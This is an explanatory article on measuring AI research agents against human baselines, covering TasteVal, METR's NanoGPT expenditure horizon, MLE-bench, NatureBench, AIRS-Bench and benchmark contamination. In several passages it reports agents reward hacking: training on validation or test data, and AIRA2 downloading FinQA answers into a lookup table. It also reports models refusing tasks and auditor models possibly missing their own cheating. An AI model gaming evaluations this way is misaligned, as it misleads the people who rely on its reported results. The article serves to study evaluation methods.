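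Both trends can be correct because progress slows during a run. Suppose the expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.95 has a compute multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5, and a model that finishes at 1 has a multiplier of 1, so a gain of about 5% in the result doubles the multiplier. The three-month doubling time describes the speed of reaching a result, while the results themselves have improved much more gradually.

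The compute multiplier also cannot measure improvement beyond the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result to a multiplier relative to the experts. If a model needs half as much computing as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 1.3, the model's multiplier is 2.6. The conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score, and adds some uncertainty to the figures for the newest models.

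Only the GPU's working time counts towards the 40 hours, so time spent thinking is excluded. Jaffe and Sherburn tried making Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval includes a small fall, and the total cost rose by 53%. A laboratory short of GPUs would accept the extra cost, but one with a fixed budget might not.

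### Refusals, cheating and secret tasks

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, and when they scored everyone on the other seven tasks, Opus 5.5's multiplier barely changed, at 2.25. They left out an earlier model, Fable 5.0, because it refused most of the tasks. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, but a laboratory that needed all eight tasks done would count a refusal as a failure.

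After each run, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 read the logs and looked for reward hacking. People checked every submission it flagged and threw out the confirmed cases, and the run then received the score of its best remaining submission. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting, and at most 10% of those from the other models. Training on the validation data was the most common violation and accounted for a third of the invalid submissions.

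Human checks of flagged submissions can remove false alarms, but they cannot find cheating that the auditor missed. The auditor ran on the same model that came first, and a model might miss cheating in its own submissions. The design does make cheating harder, because the Researcher cannot run code or see the test data, and a monitor screens each of the Coder's reports for test scores.

To protect later measurements from contamination, Jaffe and Sherburn have not released the eight tasks, so outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair or resemble the work of AI laboratories. They did publish a task they had left out of the benchmark, in which the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

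Unlike real research, every TasteVal task comes with a quick, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model had to guess how its work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so they might have done worse without it too.

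### The expenditure horizon

The average TasteVal run of Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the GPU, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much, even though both had the same allowance of GPU hours. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring salaries, model fees and computing in dollars. On this scale, the expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Below that amount the agent achieves more for the money, and above it people do.

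Suppose people can speed up a program at a cost of $2,500 per 1%. An agent finds a 1% improvement with its first $1,000 and another 0.2% with the next $2,000, then gets stuck. People would achieve only 0.4% with $1,000, so the agent is well ahead at that point. With $3,000 they would match the agent's total of 1.2%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000.

Spending $3,000 on this agent would be a mistake, however, because the last $2,000 buys an improvement that people could make for $500. The best plan is to stop the agent after $1,000 and give the rest of the work to people, which saves $1,500 on the first 1%. METR calls this $1,500 the cost saving. It reflects the agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but METR found it harder to estimate.

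METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR notes in an earlier study that Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

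To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes, then scaled up the results because the model's estimates for those six records were too low. The combined evidence suggested 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

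That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out about 500 hours that one of the contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this time would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the records they discussed.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and had them start from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their horizons are $0. The other four models, which included GPT-5.2, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with an improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 with about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth roughly half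 of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

These horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost multiplies the horizon of Opus 4.8 by 120, because an agent's progress flattens out and a small change in the slope of the human line greatly shifts the point where the two cross. At the lowest human cost, the two models swap ranks. The improvement each agent achieved is much more certain than the dollar figure attached to it.

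### Choosing where the agent starts

METR wanted to start from a record old enough that AI agents had contributed little to it, because earlier agents might already have found the improvements that agents are good at. But the record should also be recent enough that the agent does not know what people discovered afterwards. METR acknowledges that these two requirements conflict.

METR first tried speedrun record 12, from November 2024. Opus 4.7's output included a plan to apply known speedrun improvements and named one that people had introduced two records later. GPT-5.5's output never mentioned remembering anything, but some of the model's changes closely resembled those in later records. METR did not use these runs as evidence.

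Record 78, from March 2026, came after the training cutoff of every model except Opus 4.8. When METR asked the models about later records, none showed any knowledge of them. This makes copying unlikely, though GPT-5.5's earlier runs suggest that a model can use an idea without mentioning its source. Starting this late means that some of the easier gains for agents are already included. Four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR could not find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on the speedrun itself.

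### Why TasteVal and the NanoGPT study differ

In TasteVal the best model outperformed the best experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. On the NanoGPT speedrun, $10,000 bought about as much progress as one or two human contributions. Part of the difference is in the models. METR's study is from July 2026 and does not include Opus 5.5, and the models that appear in both studies come in the same order:

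| Model | Compute multiplier in TasteVal | Performance multiplier in TasteVal | Expenditure horizon on NanoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.84 | $2,300 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | $3,300 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | not tested |

Newer models do not explain all the differences between results. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 matched the best expert for about $290 a run, including model fees and GPU time, while the experts' attempts cost over $9,000. On NanoGPT, the same model fell behind people after $3,300 of spending.

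The obvious explanation is that nobody had worked on TasteVal's tasks before, whereas NanoGPT contributors had spent two years removing inefficiencies. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost people around $200 before about record 19 and $2,500 later. Most of the early records applied known techniques, something models also do well. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no newly invented components. The experts' submissions contained none either, so TasteVal's tasks evidently reward good use of known methods.

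METR's own theory partly conflicts with this explanation. METR compares research to picking apples, in which agents can reach only the low ones. In this model, earlier work by agents makes later agents look worse, but earlier work by people does not change how agents compare with people. The runs from record 12 could have tested this if the models had not already been exposed to the later records.

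The two studies also rely on different kinds of experts. TasteVal's experts were new to their task, and some had trouble with the setup. The benchmark's monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts' descriptions were too vague. Rejected experiments used no GPU time, and rejections became rarer as the experts got used to the system. The human cost on NanoGPT comes from prolific contributors who had learned the program's peculiarities over months. An agent could do better than capable newcomers and worse than these specialists, so the two results need not conflict.

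After 77 records, a typical improvement on NanoGPT is around 1%, about the same as the noise between runs. METR ran the agents' best programs more than 40 times to find out which gains were real. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the best experts measured this noise first and then ignored any smaller gain, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Rarely repeating experiments does little harm when large improvements are still available, but on NanoGPT it could waste most of an agent's budget.

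### When the curves no longer cross

The expenditure horizon is based on the assumption that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as in the 2024 results from RE-Bench. Jaffe and Sherburn compared results with spending on four TasteVal tasks, and Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at every cost they observed. They concluded that its expenditure horizon on these tasks is "not well-defined".

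Experts may still overtake the agent at a higher budget. Their attempts ended after 40 GPU hours, and an expert with ten times as long might find an approach that the agent would never try. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear evidence that more GPU time would put the experts ahead, but results from 40 hours are weak evidence about 400. Evaluators who find no crossing can report that the horizon is higher than the largest budget they tested.

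If agents lead at every budget, METR suggests reporting the price of their progress directly. An agent that keeps finding improvements for $500 per 1% is five times as cost-effective as people who need $2,500, and this ratio is meaningful even without a crossing point. METR adds that if agents led at every budget across all the work of a leading AI laboratory, they would meet many definitions of automated AI research. Four tasks on a single GPU, each with a quick and reliable score, cover very little of that work.

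## Competition rankings and published results as the human bar

Expert baselines are expensive. METR needed 61 experts for RE-Bench's seven tasks, and an average expert attempt in TasteVal cost over $9,000. Benchmark designers can avoid this expense by reusing human results from competitions or scientific papers. They get more human competitors than they could hire, and often stronger ones, but they can't control how long those people worked or what tools they used.

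### MLE-bench and its medals

On Kaggle, teams compete to build the best predictive model from a shared dataset. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past competitions into tasks for agents. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, left out the community-run ones, and checked the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to current machine-learning work. One task is to predict how mRNA vaccines degrade, and another comes from a contest to decipher ancient scrolls.

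An agent receives the competition's description and data and has 24 hours to hand in a file of predictions. The grader works out where its score would have placed on the final leaderboard, then awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

| Number of teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
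| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

In competitions with 250 to 999 teams, the bronze threshold stays at 100th place, so it tightens from the top 40% to the top 10% as the number of teams grows. This is meant to make a medal mean about the same in small and large competitions. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions by October 2024.

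Agents and people did not compete on equal terms. Human teams often have weeks or months, while an agent has a day, but an agent can use methods invented since an older competition took place. It is hard to say which advantage matters more.

Agents and human teams are also often tested on different data, because Kaggle may keep the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data again and held out part of it, usually 10%, as a new test set. They checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, but an agent's place on the leaderboard is still only an estimate.

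Rebuilding the test sets also makes contamination more likely. Every answer in a rebuilt set came from the public training data, so a model may have seen it during its own training. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of a Titanic competition's dataset after reading the first few.

### Testing for memorised solutions

Kaggle winners often explain their methods in public posts, so a model could learn a winning strategy without seeing the answers. Chan and colleagues tested for this in GPT-4o. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training, so the team averaged the probability that the base model gave to each successive token in each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions that were more familiar by this measure.

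They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and other unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the comparison could have missed a two-point effect, about a quarter of the score. A model might also recognise a competition from its data files, which rewriting the description does not disguise.

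Chan and colleagues ran a plagiarism detector on every medal-winning submission to catch outright copying. It compared the agent's code with up to 50 public programs for the same competition, and a similarity above 60% meant disqualification. A second tool, built on GPT-4o, searched the logs for rule-breaking, such as writing predictions by hand instead of training a model. Neither check led to a confirmed violation.

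This is reasonable evidence that memorisation did not explain GPT-4o's results. It is weaker evidence about stronger models, because an agent that wins medals in under 9% of attempts may be unable to carry out a winning strategy even if it remembers one. Chan and colleagues make no guarantee about later models and suggest adding new competitions regularly.

### MLE-bench scores since 2024

The best agent in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview with a scaffold built for Kaggle, won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. By March 2026, scores were far higher. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent on 30 of the 75 competitions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent won medals in 72% of attempts after 24 hours and 77% after 72 hours. Only five of the 30 are in the easiest category, compared with 22 of the 75, so easier competitions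 are unlikely to explain the rise.

More computing power explains part of AIRA2's improvement over the 2024 agents. AIRA2 used eight powerful GPUs, while the 2024 agents had a single smaller one. With the older Gemini 3.0 Pro, AIRA2's 24-hour medal rate was 41% on one GPU and 58% on eight. Switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 14 percentage points.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer a different measure, the percentile rank. For an agent that would have placed *R*th among *N* entries, it is

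$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1} \times 100,$$

so first place scores 100 and last place 0. The choice of measure changes which agent leads. A rival called CobraAgent won medals in 79% of its 24-hour attempts, more than AIRA2, but its average percentile rank was 72.7 and AIRA2's was 81.5. CobraAgent reached bronze level more often, while AIRA2 more often went far beyond it, with gold medals in 41% of attempts compared with 17%.

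The average percentile also hides large differences between competitions. After 72 hours, AIRA2 placed first in all three of its runs in each of eight competitions, but in one about toxic comments it beat fewer than 9% of the teams. Medals and percentiles can't measure any further progress in those eight.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that many winning solutions are public, and a longer search may simply give a model more chances to recall one. To avoid this, they suggest giving agents the winning solutions and asking them to do better, which would be closer to how researchers work. It would also make the old leaderboard an unfair reference, because the original teams didn't have those solutions to start from.

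### NatureBench: 90 tasks from 5,500 papers

For scientific problems, the obvious human reference is the published best result. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, used it to test whether coding agents could match the results of papers in the sister journals of Nature, such as Nature Methods and Nature Communications. They collected about 5,500 papers from ten of these journals, published between 2022 and 2025. About 2,500 were research articles, and only about 200 of those met three requirements:

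- The paper's main contribution includes a machine-learning task that can stand alone.
- The paper claims the best result so far on a measure of quality that a program can compute.
- The data are complete, public and no larger than 50 gigabytes.

Language-model agents did most of the filtering and building, and people confirmed the critical corrections. About 160 papers became working tasks. Trial runs exposed leaked answers, distorted task definitions and other faults, and Wang and colleagues repaired what they could and dropped the rest. The final 90 tasks cover six fields, including protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. They represent a small and unusually tidy part of science, because most research has no public dataset with automatic scoring.

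An agent that could read the source paper would only have to copy its method, so Wang and colleagues removed the method from each task. They kept only the files needed for any method, such as the raw measurements, and removed the original researchers' preprocessing, intermediate results and outputs. The task description does not identify the paper.

To check that the published scores were achievable, Wang and colleagues gave two agents the paper for each task and told them to reproduce its method. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published score, or exceeded it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21, including 16 of those 30. At least one agent therefore confirmed 35 of the 90 scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the other failures to the agents' ability and limited computing resources. That may be right, but nobody has shown that the other 55 scores are achievable under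 the benchmark's conditions.

### Four hours without web search

In the main test, each agent had four hours and no web search. Agents had a single consumer graphics card for most tasks and a more powerful one for the 17 heaviest. The original researchers presumably spent months on their work, so when an agent fails to match their results, these limits may be part of the reason.

The agent could submit as often as it liked, and after each submission a scoring service reported its results on the test data and how far they were from the published result. The river task was stricter because it kept the eleventh year hidden until the end. Wang and colleagues reviewed the riskiest cases and found that frequent submission was almost always honest iteration. Honest iteration can still inflate a score, just as the river agent did slightly better on its validation data than on the hidden year.

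After each run, a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked for shortcuts such as made-up outputs, recovered answers, attempts to exploit the scoring service, and fixed rules in place of a trained model. Runs the judge rejected got no score.

The main measure is the relative gap, the agent's improvement as a fraction of the published result:

$$g = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{published best}}{|\text{published best}|}$$

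When lower scores are better, the sign of *g* is reversed. An agent matches the published result if *g* is at least 0 and surpasses it if *g* is greater than 0.1. Most tasks have several parts, such as different test sets, and a task's gap is the average of its parts' gaps.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, surpassing the published result on 17.8% of tasks (16 of 90) and at least matching it on 47.8% (43 of 90). The corresponding figures were 14.4% and 44.4% for GPT-5.5, and 1.1% and 13.3% for MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest model. The test dates from June 2026 and does not include Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may do better.

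GPT-5.5 had the most invalid submissions, 13, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had none. The judge's accuracy matters because the top scores are close. GPT-5.5 matched the published result on 40 tasks, three fewer than Opus 4.7. If the judge wrongly rejected four GPT-5.5 submissions that reached the published score, GPT-5.5 should have come first on this measure. The judge was also a Claude model, like Opus 4.7, which is another reason for people to check its rejections.

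### How agents matched the published results

Wang and colleagues examined 900 runs from ten of the models and found that 32.2% of the runs matched or surpassed the published result. In 45.5% of these successes, the agent turned the scientific problem into a standard prediction task and trained a model on labelled examples. Tuning accounted for another 17.6%, and most of the rest came from general engineering and larger or pretrained models. Only 8.3% came from an alternative method based on reasoning about the science.

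When agents fell short, the most common reason was a poor choice of method (45.1%), followed by too little time or computing power (24.4%). They misunderstood the task in only 3.1% of failures. Agents that chose the same broad type of method as the paper matched its result in 37.7% of runs, compared with 29.6% for the others.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by translating problems into familiar forms, with little scientific invention. Most of the source papers also adapted established methods to a new setting, so the contrast with human researchers is smaller than it sounds. But the researchers had to recognize that the problem was worth solving and find suitable data, whereas NatureBench provides agents with the problem and the data.

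Beating a paper's score is also easier than improving on its method overall. Some of the original methods had several goals, but the benchmark ranks agents on one main measure for each part of a task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can concentrate on that measure and ignore the other goals.

### AIRS-Bench

In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to machine-learning research. Their 20 tasks come from 17 papers and include forecasting, predicting molecular properties, answering questions and writing code. For each task, they confirmed the best score in the cited paper, checked that it used the same measure and data, and replaced it if they found a better one. They built about 100 tasks this way before choosing the final 20.

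Agents get 24 hours on one GPU and no starting program. They may download pretrained models, but they receive no information about the method or score in the paper.

The best published result is a demanding reference because it is the top result from everyone who tried and published, but it is not always purely human. For SVAMP, a set of mathematical word problems, the published accuracy of 94.2% comes from a paper on improving large language models on such problems. An agent that reaches this accuracy has matched researchers who were using a language model themselves.

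Lupidi and colleagues normalise the results on a logarithmic scale. They first convert each score *s* to

$$\phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{\text{optimal}}|,$$

where the optimal score is 1 for accuracy and 0 for an error. The normalised score is then

$$\frac{\phi(\text{agent}) - \phi(\text{worst})}{\phi(\text{published best}) - \phi(\text{worst})}.$$

The worst result from any agent scores 0 and the best published result scores 1. On the logarithmic scale, going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each removes nine tenths of the remaining errors.

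In the first tests, in February 2026, none of the 14 combinations of models and scaffolds averaged above 0.40, and agents beat the best published result on four tasks. In August, *AI Research Preference Models* reported an average of 0.684 for a newer agent. The average rose to 0.729 when a second model ran small pilot experiments to help decide which ideas to run in full.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, where it beat the published best on 11 of the 20 tasks. They read the code for all 20 and judged only six of the 11 successes to be clean. For FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset with its answers and built a lookup table. For a task about what pronouns refer to, it had trained on the test data. In the other three, it had started from pretrained models that had probably seen the test problems or had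 already learned a very similar task. In four of the six clean successes, the agent predicted molecular properties using models it had trained from scratch.

### One result on two scales

Suppose that the worst agent on a task has an accuracy of 0.50, the published best is 0.90, and a new agent reaches 0.95. NatureBench's relative gap is

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90}{0.90} = 0.056.$$

The agent has matched the published result but is well short of the required 0.1. For AIRS-Bench, the distances from perfect accuracy are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, which convert to 0.301, 1 and 1.301. The normalised score is

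$$\frac{1.301 - 0.301}{1 - 0.301} = 1.43.$$

One formula makes the agent's lead look small, and the other makes it look large. They drift further apart as the agent improves:

| Agent's accuracy | Relative gap (NatureBench) | Normalised score (AIRS-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.111 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.056 | 1.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.100 | 2.43 |
| 1.00 | 0.111 | Infinite |

An agent with an accuracy of 0.99 makes a tenth as many errors as the best published method, yet it still does not surpass that method by NatureBench's rule, which requires a gap greater than 0.1. If the published best were slightly higher, no agent could surpass it. For a measure that cannot exceed 1, the largest possible gap from a published best of *b* is (1 − *b*)/*b*, and this is greater than 0.1 only if

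$$b < \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.909.$$

The limit disappears if the paper reports errors instead. Reducing an error rate from 0.10 to 0.05 is the same improvement as raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, but it gives a gap of 0.5. Whether an agent surpasses a paper can therefore depend on which of the two measures the paper reports.

This ceiling may explain why ten of the twelve models matched the published result on three of NatureBench's five relational-reasoning tasks, but no model surpassed it on any of the five. Published scores close to 1 would produce this pattern, but so would small genuine improvements. In their discussion of the benchmark's validity, Wang and colleagues address extreme scores but not the ceiling. Readers can allow for the ceiling by giving more weight to the 47.8% of tasks that Opus 4.7 matched than to the 17.8% it surpassed.

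Wang and colleagues explain why some gaps are hugely negative. If a paper reports an error close to zero, even a decent agent's error can be many times larger, and one such task can dominate an average. Opus 4.7 had a median gap of −0.007 but a mean of −4.54. A task without a valid submission counts as −1, so submitting nothing can score better than submitting a valid but poor result. They therefore rely on the shares of tasks on which an agent matches or surpasses the published result, with the median as a supplement.

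AIRS-Bench's formula, as Lupidi and colleagues define it, has no such ceiling, but a perfect result gets an infinite score because the logarithm is infinite there. Hambardzumyan and colleagues marked the affected scores with an infinity sign and wrote that these are "usually due to unfair solutions". On FinQA, one of the four runs reached a perfect score by cheating. This made the average normalised score infinite, even though the average accuracy over the four runs was 0.67, below the published 0.78.

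The lower end of the scale is also a problem because it depends on the worst agent tested so far. If a weaker agent with an accuracy of 0.20 were added to the example above, the score of an agent with an accuracy of 0.80 would rise from 0.57 to 0.67, even though its accuracy stayed the same.

A very bad result can also hide real progress. In predicting a molecule's free energy, AIRA2's best run had an error 26% below the published best but a normalised score of only 1.01. In a language task, its best run cut the error by 41% and scored 1.30. The scores imply that the worst run on the free-energy task had an error about a trillion times the published best, which makes the scale so long that a 26% improvement barely changes the score.

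### Credit above the reference

Many benchmarks avoid these problems by recording only whether an agent reached the human reference. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored runs released by other researchers to see what information this loses. Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants seek the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. Its official score is the agent's average contest performance, which is not capped at the human level.

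Dong and colleagues sorted the top ten agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. More tiers mean the benchmark separates the agents better.

| How the same runs are scored | Tiers among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Official contest performance | 3 |
| Pass or fail against the median human | 1 |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none above | 1 |
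| Graded credit below and above the median human | 3 |

Five models pass 39 of the 40 contests under pass-or-fail scoring, which makes the benchmark look solved. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, some by much more than others, but pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure these differences. Partial credit below the human level doesn't distinguish the leading agents either, because they already score above that level.

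Benchmarks that seem saturated are usually made harder. Dong and colleagues tested this approach by raising the pass mark from the median human to the contest winner. The later models then fell into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. A pass mark shows differences only between agents whose ability is close to it, so raising it reveals differences among stronger agents but hides those among weaker ones.

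Graded credit is less useful when few agents exceed the reference. On MLE-bench, only 10.8% of runs beat the gold-medal score. Medals separate the top ten agents into four tiers, while graded credit separates them into three because a few Kaggle metrics with extreme values add noise. MLE-bench therefore doesn't need graded credit yet, at least for the runs available to Dong and colleagues.

Some tasks can only be scored as pass or fail. A software bug, for example, is usually either fixed or not, and a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified contained no quantity that an agent could keep improving. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, 18 of the 89 tests measure a quantity such as running time, but they compare it with a threshold and then discard it. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these and kept the numbers. In one task that involved speeding up a financial calculation,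 three models passed every time, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Keeping the numbers also helped to expose two runs that had passed by reward hacking, because their results stood out.

### A graded score with dated references

Dong and colleagues propose a score that starts at 0 for a weak baseline, reaches 1 at the human or expert reference and continues up to 3:

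$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

*J* is the agent's measured result, such as a running time, and the other two values are the baseline and the reference. An invalid submission scores 0. The scale is logarithmic, as in RE-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's running time of 47 seconds earned 1.60, but it adds limits at both ends.

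In the river task, the baseline error is 0.52 metres and the hydrologists' is 0.24. The agent's error of 0.31 scores 0.67, slightly below the 0.75 it scored on the ordinary scale. An agent with an error of 0.12, half the hydrologists', would score 1.90. The score stops rising at an error of about 0.05, so a perfect forecast scores 3 instead of infinity.

The score uses a logarithm because only a logarithm meets two requirements. The score should not depend on whether the error is in metres or feet, and improvements should add up, so that halving a running time twice earns twice as much as halving it once. An ordinary scale can also let a few tasks decide the result. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks would contribute 79% of the total on an ordinary scale, compared with 11% on the logarithmic scale. Dong and colleagues recommend the ordinary scale, with the same limits, for measures without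 a natural zero, including many of Kaggle's.

The upper limit of 3 is a convention that keeps any one task from dominating the total score. This matters most when the reference barely beats the baseline. In a benchmark of software speed-ups, one expert had made a program only 0.1% faster, and without a limit that task would have made up a third of the total score. Dong and colleagues advise replacing the reference with a stronger one if agents often reach the limit. A cheating agent could still earn a 3, so the score depends on a strict check for invalid work. That check would have needed to reject the answers that AIRA2 downloaded for FinQA.

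Dong and colleagues would also date the baseline and the reference and then leave both unchanged. AIRS-Bench's lower end is not fixed, because any new agent can set a new worst result. Its upper end could move as well. *AI Research Preference Models* reports new best results on two of the 20 tasks, and if the benchmark's designers adopted those as the reference, a score of 1 on those tasks would mean matching another agent. With a fixed date, a score of 1 continues to mean the best result that researchers had published by early 2026, however far agents exceed it.

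Fixed references also let benchmark designers add harder tasks without losing the old results. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" half and reran only three agents on both. This was enough to put all the earlier models on the new scale, with accuracy within one to three points of rerunning them all.

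## What counts as contamination and how it is detected

A language model gets nearly all its abilities from training data, so learning something useful before the test is not contamination in itself. A hydrologist who attempts the river task also brings years of reading and practice. Contamination involves the benchmark's own tasks or answers. Whether knowing them distorts the score, and so counts as contamination rather than ordinary expertise, depends on which ability the evaluators want to measure.

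### Five things a model might have learned

An answer the model memorised in training contaminates the result as much as one the agent downloads. If the training data included the eleventh year of river readings, the agent could reproduce them without forecasting anything.

Memorizing only a task's description is less serious than memorizing its solution, because the agent receives the description anyway. But descriptions and solutions often appear on the same web page, so a model that can recite the description may also have learned the solution.

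Near-copies are harder to judge. The training data might contain that year's readings from a gauge two kilometres downstream, which nearly reveal the answer. For puzzles and programming exercises, a near-copy is the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for near-copies in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the contest site Codeforces.

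A model might instead have practised on thousands of other rivers. It would then forecast rivers well, which is all the town wants, but its score would be weak evidence that it can analyse other kinds of data.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on near-copies of benchmark questions also improves accuracy on other questions. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, so the model had learned something about MuSR puzzles beyond the ones it trained on. It did not improve on a separate set of detective stories, but it scored near chance on those before and after training, so they may have been too hard for it. Training on near-copies of MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on a second programming test, from 55% to 67%, while training on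 near-copies of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic hardly helped even with the original puzzles.

Finally, the model might know a published method that suits the river, such as a standard formula for how long rain takes to flow downstream. A good hydrologist would know it too, so this matters only if the evaluators want to show that the agent can invent methods.

| What the model learned | What a high score can still support | What it cannot support |
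|---|---|---|
| The answer | Nothing about ability | Any claim about ability |
| Only the task description | Success on new tasks | A claim that the task was unfamiliar |
| Near-copies of the task | Success on almost identical problems | Success on new problems |
| Other tasks of the same kind | Success on more tasks of that kind | General ability in the field |
| A published method that fits | Skill in choosing and applying known methods | Ability to invent methods |

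### Agents that reuse published methods

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how closely agents' methods resemble human ones. They gave six agents six machine-learning tasks, each with and without a folder of human researchers' papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten solutions. Ten of the 72 configurations matched or beat the best published human result: eight on labelling emotions in short texts (GoEmotions), one on identifying bird species and one on forecasting weather data. No agent reached the human best on the other three tasks.

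To compare methods, Yang and colleagues described each one as a list of choices, one for each module, such as the type of model or the way of combining predictions. The distance between an agent's method *a* and the collected human methods *H* is

$$d(a, H) = \min_{h \in H}\ (\text{number of modules in which } a \text{ and } h \text{ differ}).$$

If a human forecasts a river using rainfall data, a neural network and an average of five models, and the agent does the same but uses a single model instead of averaging five, the distance is 1.

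In 45.3% of cases the agent's method matched a human method in every module, and in another 28.4% it differed from the nearest human method in one module. Only 3.2% of the methods did not fit the scheme built from human designs. The agents seldom looked these designs up. Five of the six agents could search the web, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 configurations, and agents that had a folder of papers opened only 5.4% of the papers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents relied mainly on what they had learned in training.

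This does not make the ten successes contaminated. Human researchers also combine published methods, and an employer who needs a good emotion classifier has no reason to care where its design came from. Familiarity with the literature was also evidently not enough by itself, since the best agent's error on one forecasting task was 34.7% higher than the best human result.

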